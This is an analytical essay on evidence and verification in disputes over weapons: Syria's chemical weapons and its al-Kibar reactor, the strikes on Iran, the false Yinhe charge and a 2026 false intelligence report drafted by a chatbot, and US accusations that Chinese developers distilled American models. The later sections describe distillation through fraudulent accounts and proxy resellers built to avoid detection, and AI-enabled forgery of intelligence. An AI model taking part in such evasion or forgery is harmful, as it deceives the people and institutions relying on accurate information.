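The new government invited the OPCW back. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites the next month. In May 2026 they uncovered a cache of chemical munitions that Assad's government had never declared, along with related materials and extensive documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security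 Council the find was a "momentous discovery".

Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reported that the OPCW had disclosed the find in its monthly update of 26 May. The cache confirmed that Syria's declaration had been false, which inspectors had long suspected but could not prove without free access. The missed violation lasted more than twelve years, in a country under closer chemical inspection than almost any other. The rockets also strengthen the case that Assad's forces carried out the Ghouta attack. The UN team of 2013 had no mandate to determine who was responsible.

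The discovery has less bearing on Douma because sarin rockets are a different weapon from chlorine cylinders and cannot show who flew a helicopter on the evening of the attack. Flight orders or unit records would be better evidence, if the documents include any.

In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September it had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria's state news agency said the government was also seeking to hold those responsible to account (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026). On 24 November Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias, commended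 Syria's cooperation.

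## Strikes on suspected nuclear sites in Syria and Iran

Bashar al-Assad's government hid a nuclear reactor as well as chemical weapons. Israel bombed the unfinished reactor in September 2007. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants, and the United States joined nine days later. Syria and Iran both belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In both cases, outsiders knew a good deal about what the country could make and much less about whether it had decided to build a bomb.

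### The reactor at al-Kibar

From about 2001, American agencies picked up signs that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with senior Syrian officials, and by 2005 they had traced a joint project to eastern Syria. At the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials told reporters that a search of satellite images then revealed a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already complete, but it had no visible cooling system or heavy power supply, so the images could not show what it was for.

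In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken at the site over a period of time. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images, which established that both showed the same building. Photographs from the construction period showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and a pattern of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, like the one in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The Syrians later added thin walls and a false roof that disguised the building's outline. No power lines led out of the building, and the design was poorly suited to research.

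The agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had worked together on nuclear matters for years. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They still believed it was for weapons, because they could think of no other use for the plutonium, but they had found no reprocessing plant nearby to extract the plutonium from used fuel, and no work on a bomb. One official insisted that "low" described how much evidence they had, not how sure they were. But a president deciding whether to bomb needed to know how likely it was that Syria wanted a weapon.

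Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked President Bush to destroy the reactor. In his memoir *Decision Points*, Bush recalls telling Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said the country had a weapons programme. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for a strike but, by his own account, nobody else at the meeting agreed. He attributed this partly to the bad intelligence about Iraq's weapons. The officials at the briefing also said earlier experience had taught them to separate evidence from assessment more strictly.

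The administration preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force to get the reactor dismantled or disabled before it ran. Israel thought there was too little time. Syria had finished the pipeline and pump house in early August, and analysts could then see nothing left to build, although weeks or months of testing probably remained. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, before it held any fuel. American officials said that Israel had neither sought nor received their approval. The two governments had much the same evidence, but Israel's leaders considered a Syrian bomb a threat to their country's existence, so they had reason to act on a lower probability.

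Syria did not retaliate. The United States kept the intelligence secret for seven months, partly because it feared that publicity would force Assad to respond. Meanwhile, Syria blew up the remains, removed equipment under tarpaulins and put up a new building on the site. The demolition briefly exposed the heavy concrete parts of the reactor, which strengthened the American case, but it also destroyed much of what inspectors would have wanted to examine.

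Assad's government said the site had been a conventional military base. According to Reuters' *IAEA finds uranium traces in Syria* (2025), the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor but could not confirm this. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that the agency took samples at three related locations in 2024 and found uranium that came from human activity. Such traces are evidence of undeclared nuclear work, but they don't show that the building was a reactor.

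In July 2026 the new Syrian government told the agency about a hidden store, where inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the contents. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reports that they found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. The agency confirmed that Israel had bombed a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the fuel domestically. The American officials had given no answer in 2008 when reporters asked where the fuel would have come from, so they had either missed the fuel plant or kept their knowledge of it secret.

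The intelligence on the reactor was therefore right, and the judgement that it was meant for weapons probably was too. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the reactor was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). But he added that "intentions cannot be judged", and the findings reported so far do not include a reprocessing plant.

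### What Iran could do, and what it intended

Iran's case was different because inspectors already knew about its main plants. A 2015 agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium beyond 3.67% uranium-235, enough for a power station. President Trump left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran later began enriching far beyond them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% by 13 June 2025. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons had ever produced such material.

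The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon. Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% uranium contained about 265 kg, or enough for ten. It still had to be enriched to about 90%, the usual grade for weapons, but little of the work remained. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Making it from 1.75 kg of 60% uranium takes about 2.2 units, or roughly 1% as much, if the waste contains 20%.

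Nobody seriously disputed this capability. American officials estimated that Iran, if it chose to, could produce weapons-grade uranium in less than two weeks and perhaps a bomb within months, according to the BBC's *Iran significantly growing uranium stockpile, warns UN nuclear agency*.

The dispute was about whether Iran had made that choice. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In the same testimony, quoted in Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025), she warned that Iranians were discussing nuclear weapons more openly. But when Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced the attack on 13 June, he said that Iran had recently taken new steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a weapon within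 months or a year. Israel did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check this. Trump sided with Netanyahu and said that Gabbard was wrong.

The IAEA's investigation of old sites did not resolve the dispute. In a report of 31 May 2025, the agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that the agency linked three sites to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and said Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment from it at Turquzabad until 2018. But the agency had "no credible indications" of a similar programme still under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) judged the same findings more harshly in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT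 Safeguards Report May 2025* and wanted the IAEA's board to censure Iran and refer it to the Security Council.

Iran replied that sabotage had contaminated the sites. It also noted, correctly, that the text of the NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60%, and said that inspectors were monitoring all of it. But Iran had no civilian need for so much of this material, so the stock is fair evidence that it wanted the option of building a bomb quickly. The stock could not show that Iran had decided to build one, because it would also be useful as a bargaining chip in Iran's talks with the United States.

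### From a finding of non-compliance to two wars

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its inspection agreement, for the first time in almost twenty years. The board cited Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material but did not accuse it of building a weapon. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to allow more time for cooperation. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), inspectors were due to visit the plant, at Isfahan, on the day Israel attacked.

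Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the deal on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution.

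The agency had to fall back on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The vehicles might have been moving the uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else. An inspector inside the tunnels could have found out which.

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February. The next day, the agency reported that it could not verify the size of the stockpile or whether Iran had stopped enriching. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. According to Time (2026), Trump said afterwards that Iran would have had a weapon within two weeks, while Grossi said that the IAEA had "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb". Gabbard's written testimony for a Senate hearing on 18 March said that Iran had not rebuilt its ability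 to enrich uranium, but she left this out when she read her statement aloud.

Trump's claim is hard to believe. Iran's known enrichment plants were wrecked, so it could have made weapons-grade uranium that fast only in a hidden plant, and his own intelligence agencies had seen no rebuilding. But without inspectors, nobody could say where the uranium was, which made the claim harder to refute.

The two sides agreed on a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum to end the war on 18 June, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Grossi said the memorandum required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final deal, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported. The deadline for that deal passed in August. In early September the United States destroyed five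 Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan.

On 9 September the IAEA's board finally reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3. The Western governments behind the resolution complained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that fifteen months of patience had produced no improvement. Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power station that month, their only inspection of the quarter. In December Iran's foreign minister said his country was still willing to negotiate, but Trump had already said the United States did not need a deal.

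### Delay, and the loss of monitoring

The main argument for the strikes is that they bought time. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that nearly 22,000 centrifuges were out of action. The institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. Iranian officials said they had stopped enriching because of the damage, and the intelligence in Gabbard's written testimony supports this. Syria never ran a reactor at al-Kibar, and Islamic State later seized the surrounding area.

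The argument against the strikes is that they left the enriched uranium in place but ended most of the monitoring. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that in February 2026 the IAEA and Western powers believed most of the uranium enriched to 60% was intact. Three months into the second war, the agency's assessment was much the same as on the day before the war began, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026).

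| Subject | What inspectors knew on 12 June 2025 | What they knew in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% uranium | 440.9 kg, of which they had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unknown |
| Three working enrichment plants | Open to inspection | Destroyed or badly damaged, with no inspection |
| New plant at Isfahan | First visit due the next day | Never visited, condition unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | No access |

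In February 2021, before the strikes, Iran stopped applying the agreement that allowed wider inspections, so it could already have built up a secret stock of centrifuges. Iran is also responsible for keeping inspectors out after the strikes. The IAEA says no state can suspend its inspection agreement, and Western governments say nothing technical prevents a return. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable". The legal argument is weak, but the worry behind it is understandable, because a report that places 400 kg of uranium in a particular tunnel would help an attacker choose a target.

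Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, concluded that the 2025 strikes had badly damaged both the nuclear programme and the system for verifying it. Iran probably needs longer to make a bomb than it did in early June 2025, because it would first have to install centrifuges somewhere. But enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes so little work that a fairly small hidden plant might be enough, and with verification weakened, other governments would have less warning. The Institute for Science and International Security has named a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild.

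The closest precedent is Osirak, the French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel bombed on 7 June 1981. Supporters of the strike credit it with keeping Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb before the Gulf War. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor had been a poor route to a bomb, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to make plutonium for weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which used Iraqi sources, found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path but also led it to start a covert weapons programme. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies had missed most of the work.

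This is strong evidence that the strike did not end the danger from Iraq, though nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. Syria apparently did not respond as Iraq had. It had relied on North Korea for its reactor, and it fell into civil war less than four years after the reactor was bombed. Iran is more like Iraq than Syria, because it has its own nuclear scientists and can make its own centrifuges. Nothing made public by December 2026 shows that Iran has begun a secret weapons programme since the strikes, but inspectors are confined to one power station, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would have been in June 2025.

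## False reports about two Chinese ships, 1993 and 2026

In spring 2026, during the second war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an American analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot. The United States had made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of taking ingredients for poison gas to Iran.

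### The voyage of the *Yinhe*

The *Yinhe*, a container ship of 19,237 tons with a crew of 28, left China in mid-July 1993. American officials believed it was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Chemists can make mustard gas from thiodiglycol, and thionyl chloride is an ingredient of nerve gas (Los Angeles Times, *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran*, 1993).

John Tkacik, then a China specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau, described the affair in a 2001 interview excerpted in van Heijst (2018). He and his colleagues thought they had "solid gold" intelligence. It reached the White House in the president's daily briefing, and word spread that Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, was planning to stop the ship on the high seas.

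The CIA feared that if the United States told China about its intelligence, the Chinese would get rid of the evidence. American diplomats therefore began with a general question about Chinese law, and the foreign ministry confirmed that selling such a chemical to Iran would be illegal. That left only the question of whether the chemicals were aboard. The American ambassador made the accusation after the ship had left Chinese ports, when China could no longer settle the matter by opening the container on its own dock.

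In Singapore, customs officers found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list. The containers in the hold stood too close together for anyone to open the doors, so the officers only shone flashlights down. They confirmed that the container existed but could not check what was in it. At the next stop, Jakarta, American defence attachés watched the ship for all twelve hours it spent in port.

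The United States first tried quietly to persuade China to turn the ship around. In early August China made the dispute public, accused the United States of "bullying" and said the cargo for Iran was paper products, metals and machine parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. American warships and aircraft tracked the ship, which spent more than three weeks in international waters without a port. President Jiang Zemin told American congressmen that it was carrying no banned chemicals, and China offered to allow a check at Dubai, The Independent reported.

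The United States, China and Saudi Arabia eventually agreed that Saudi officials would direct an inspection at the port of Dammam. They had to devise the arrangement themselves because the Chemical Weapons Convention had opened for signature only that January and was not yet in force. Tkacik recalled that about 23 people from the CIA attended. They went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens.

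The inspectors then searched the other containers, about 600 in all. On 2 September the State Department insisted that several more days of work remained, though China was already announcing that the search had vindicated it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Two days later the department admitted that the inspection had found no trace of either chemical.

### Why the United States did not apologise

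Mike McCurry, the State Department's spokesman, called the inconvenience to the ship and the Chinese and Saudi governments "unfortunate". He did not apologise, and he defended acting on what he said was credible information from several sources. The next day China demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a front-page editorial on the affair, as the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported. The United States still refused to apologise.

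Some American officials privately maintained that the Chinese had secretly unloaded the chemicals or thrown them overboard. One said that nobody can track a ship "minute by minute". A commentator in the South China Morning Post replied that the US Navy had kept the *Yinhe* under close surveillance all the way. According to Tkacik's account, the suspect container was still aboard at Dammam, so somebody would have had to reach it in a tightly packed hold, empty it and fill it with toys, or swap it in port while Americans were watching. The officials' theory isn't impossible, but they offered no evidence for it. They treated an empty search as proof of successful concealment, as American analysts later did in Iraq.

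Tkacik thought two other explanations were possible. The chemicals might have been meant for that container but never reached it, or China might have planted false information to embarrass the United States. He said American analysts never worked out which explanation was right. China's decision to publicise the dispute does not help to choose between them, because a government that had simply checked its records would have been as confident as one that had planted the information.

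One senior official said he did not care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because the important thing was that other countries saw the United States acting against such exports. This is poor reasoning about deterrence, because an exporter gains less by obeying the rules if the United States pursues ships whether or not they carry forbidden goods.

The United States also lost some credibility because of the mistake. Robert Gates, by then retired as head of the CIA, worried that it would make everyone "super-cautious" about acting on later intelligence. Tkacik said that Chinese officials cited the *Yinhe* from then on as a reason not to listen to American accusations. He had other evidence that China was selling weapons to Iran and helping Pakistan with nuclear technology, and he thought the false charge had made these better-supported ones easier to dismiss. Tkacik was a participant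 recalling events eight years later, but American newspapers had predicted this effect at the time. People in China remember the affair as American bullying, and Chinese accounts add that someone jammed the ship's satellite navigation.

### A chatbot's report, spring 2026

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) made the later incident public on 18 September 2026. It relied on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. Other outlets repeated this account, so their articles add no evidence.

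*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error occurred. An analyst for a US special operations command had intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Readers apparently took it for ordinary analysis because the format was familiar.

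All four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two, including one of the first pair, said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used AI to write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). CNN did not explain what prompted the closer look. A routine procedure for tracing such claims may have caught the error very late, or the military may have been lucky that one person was suspicious.

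One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though the second remark is a personal judgement. China responded to weeks of pressure on the *Yinhe* with protests and a demand for compensation, and it might have done the same in 2026. But American forces never forcibly boarded the *Yinhe*, and an armed boarding in a war zone could have led to deaths that neither government intended.

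CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the ship's destination is also unknown. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate comment.

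Reaction in the Chinese press was milder than in 1993. Feng (2026) quoted two Chinese experts in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Shen Yi of Fudan University proposed that the two countries set up ways to prevent technical failures from becoming security crises, which he thought they could do without sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, recommended checking information against several sources. This is sound advice, but a chatbot that merges public data with intercepts can make one mistaken inference look like agreement between two sources.

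### Time to check, and someone to do it

| | *Yinhe*, 1993 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Never established | A chatbot misidentified the cargo |
| Time available for checking | About seven weeks from departure to the end of the inspection | Unknown, but aircraft were in the air before officials found the error |
| Who could inspect | Saudi officials, with Americans and Chinese present | Only American forces, by boarding the ship |
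| Known cost of the charge | A delayed voyage, a claim for $13 million and lost credibility | An aborted operation, made public six days before Xi Jinping was due in Washington |

In 1993 the slow voyage gave China time to deny the charge and then prove its denial with its accuser present. CNN's account of the later case gives no sign that American officials raised the charge with China before they prepared to board. They may have had the same reason for silence as the CIA had in 1993, since a warned smuggler can throw the evidence overboard. But secrecy also kept them from asking China, the one party that could have told them at once what the cargo was. If they had gone ahead, the cargo would not have been inspected until they boarded the ship.

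The 2026 error was easier to correct in one respect, because the Americans already held the intercepts and manifest data that the chatbot had misread. A careful reader could catch the mistake by rereading them, but nobody could have cleared the *Yinhe* from information the Americans already had.

It is less certain that anyone has time for such reading. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for military operations, could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to figures from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson quoted by GZERO Media (2026). Manson found that the ability to cross-check Maven's results was eroding as the work sped up. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had announced a strategy to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level. Different parts of the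 government use different tools under different safety rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, and Schuler adds that no single standard exists for verifying the tools' output.

Searching more cargoes also produces more false alarms, even with a good tool. Suppose a chatbot reviews 10,000 cargoes, two of which contain weapons parts. It flags both, but also wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent cargoes, so it raises about 12 alarms, 10 of them false. If human reviewers reject nine in ten false alarms and keep both true ones, one false alarm remains, and two-thirds of the reports that pass review are correct. If they reject only one in ten, nine remain, and less than a fifth of the reports that pass are correct.

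The second kind of reviewer may be common. Defense One (2026) described research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". It would explain how an analyst with access to the original intelligence could pass on a false reading of it, although CNN's account does not show what the analyst was thinking. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the error happened under direct human supervision. A rule that a person must approve every decision would therefore not have prevented it. The rule would also have to require that person to look at the underlying evidence.

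### Honest errors and planted evidence

The month before CNN's story, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned in Honolulu that hostile states and groups were using simple AI tools to undermine leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. His staff had used AI deepfakes to play pranks on him, and he said an outsider probably could not have told them from the real thing. He was not talking about the Chinese ship, and CNN's report gives no sign that anyone had planted the false information about it.

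A model's error and a forgery may produce identical reports, but they call for different checks. An analyst can find a model's misreading of a manifest by going back to the original. But if a forger has altered the original, the analyst needs evidence that the forger could not have altered, such as a physical search of the cargo. A second model reading the same files might catch a misreading, but it would probably repeat a forger's claim.

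A forger also chooses what the false evidence will show. A model's mistakes need not favour any particular accusation, and most will be too dull to provoke a crisis. A forger who wants to make two rivals fight, or to discredit an accuser in advance, will plant a claim that officials already half believe. The forged Niger documents fitted American suspicions of Iraq, but crude mistakes exposed them within hours. A forger with a current language model could easily avoid such mistakes.

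The two dangers can also combine. Bradley said the United States was working to protect its intelligence data from AI agents that might break in and alter it. An attacker who changed a few lines of shipping data could lead an analyst's chatbot to a false conclusion. Officials who later traced the mistake might blame the chatbot and never look for the intruder.

Better forgeries would also help guilty states. An American counter-intelligence official told Defense One that AI had made deception "scalable" and that every source of information would become increasingly suspect. A guilty government could then dismiss a genuine photograph or intercept as AI-generated, and the accuser would need to show where the evidence came from and who had handled it since. Intelligence agencies are usually reluctant to reveal either. People believed that the *Yinhe*'s container held toys because Saudi, Chinese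 and American officials had all watched the doors open.

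## American accusations against Chinese AI developers in 2026

In 2026 the United States accused Chinese companies of theft for copying American models, and of evading its export controls to obtain banned American chips. No treaty limits AI development, and China had not promised to respect the American controls, so these charges, unlike those over the 9M729, did not allege a breach of a mutual agreement. They still show how governments argue over evidence about AI and how such disputes affect diplomacy.

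### The charge against Moonshot

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, saves the answers and uses them as training examples for its own model, which picks up some of the stronger model's abilities at lower cost. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

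In mid-July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot described K3 as competitive with Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic that was then the most advanced one widely available. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3. He said the company had used a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

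CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* pointed out that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this. He also published no evidence. Anthropic can see the requests that reach its models, but not the software a customer uses to send them. The detail about an internal platform therefore came either from secret intelligence or from an inference from the pattern of requests. If it was intelligence, the United States had the same reason to withhold it as it had to withhold its intelligence on the Russian missile. But Kratsios named both models on the first day, which gave Moonshot a specific claim to answer.

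The White House had been making the general charge since April, when Kratsios issued a memorandum on what he called adversarial distillation. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* quotes the memorandum's argument that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the copies. In a cable that month, the State Department told its embassies to draw attention to theft by Chinese AI companies and named Moonshot, according to Quartz (2026).

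### What the evidence could show

The most detailed public evidence against Moonshot was five months old and concerned earlier models. In February, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic traced the accounts to Moonshot through metadata sent with the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

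Account records like these can show who was using Claude, but they are weaker evidence of why, and outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of them. An engineer at Moonshot might use Claude to write software or to compare it with Kimi, which would break Anthropic's rules on access from China without being distillation. Requests are also harder to attribute when they come through a reseller. Anthropic described proxy services that resell access to Western models, including a network that ran tens of thousands of accounts at once (Fortune, 2026). If such a service has many customers, its traffic does not identify any one of them.

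Anthropic also accused the Chinese company Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks. Piyush Sharma, who runs an AI security company, told CyberScoop that with so many interactions "the goal was clearly replication". But the average is only about 27 interactions per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach. The total is alarming if one organisation controlled all the accounts, but much less so if a reseller had opened them for thousands of separate customers. The content of the requests is better evidence than their number. Thousands of similar requests for step-by-step reasoning on the same topics would be hard to explain as ordinary work.

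Similar outputs are weaker evidence. Kimi has sometimes introduced itself as Claude, which could be a result of distillation. It could also have learned the name from the many Claude conversations posted online, which any developer training on web text would collect. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's systems, he said it was too early to tell. The same week, British and American government testers found K3 well below other leading models in cyber capabilities. This is weak evidence either way, since an imperfect copy and an independent model could both fall short.

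None of this evidence shows the last step in the charge, that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. Moonshot said it would publish K3's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, on 27 July. Researchers can use weights to test how a model behaves, but the weights do not include a record of its training data. Direct proof would require Moonshot's training records or a witness inside the company.

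### The replies

Moonshot did not answer requests for comment from several news organisations, but one of its employees, Randy Xia, replied on X. He wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to do its research, distillation, training and release in 15 days, which he joked was a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

This is a good argument against the charge that Moonshot built K3 mainly by copying Fable, but a weaker one against the narrower charge that it used Fable's outputs late in training. Developers usually spend months training a large model on general text and add examples of good answers towards the end, so Moonshot could have added Fable's outputs in the last two weeks, though the schedule would have been tight. Xia's reply also did not address the earlier Claude models that Anthropic had accused Moonshot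 of querying.

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence", had no legal basis, and left out how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. The last point is weak, because distillation is one way for a developer to follow a rival quickly. The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none of them. Moonshot also gives its models away for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids this use of its own.

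*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that independent researchers also objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3. These innovations show that Moonshot did original work, but they don't rule out distillation, since a company can do both.

If Anthropic's February account is accurate, Moonshot probably collected Claude's outputs on a large scale. The charge that Moonshot used Fable to build K3 may be true but is unproven. Even with full evidence, it would be hard to say where permissible distillation ends. Kratsios called distillation "legitimate" when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models and unacceptable when it is "large-scale, covert" and "industrial", but he gave no figures to define these terms.

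### The chips

In the same post, Kratsios also said that Moonshot had "acquired" servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed" GB300s in Thailand, "likely" to train its models. The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. He again published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

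The word "accessed" could refer to smuggled machines, machines bought by a foreign subsidiary, or computing time rented from a Thai data centre, and export rules may treat these differently. American officials had already been examining whether companies were using a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The word "likely" is an admission that the government did not know what the chips had been used for. The Commerce Department was still investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had obtained access to American chips illegally.

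Chips should be easier to trace than distillation because they are physical goods with serial numbers, invoices and shipping records. But nobody can tell from a finished model's quality which chips were used to train it, and at least one Chinese developer, Z.AI, has built a data centre that runs entirely on Chinese chips.

Chip smuggling is well documented. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. But their conviction is not evidence about where Moonshot got its computing power.

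### Sanctions threats and the September summit

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, responded to the distillation dispute by threatening sanctions. He also said that Chinese companies could be added to the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American technology. Analysts told Reuters that the threats could wreck the AI safety talks that the two governments were planning for September (*As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant, said that Chinese retaliation might also stop Presidents Trump and Xi from meeting on 24 September. China was considering restricting foreigners' access to its models.

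Both meetings went ahead. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue was part of the September trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Before the summit, the two sides also discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

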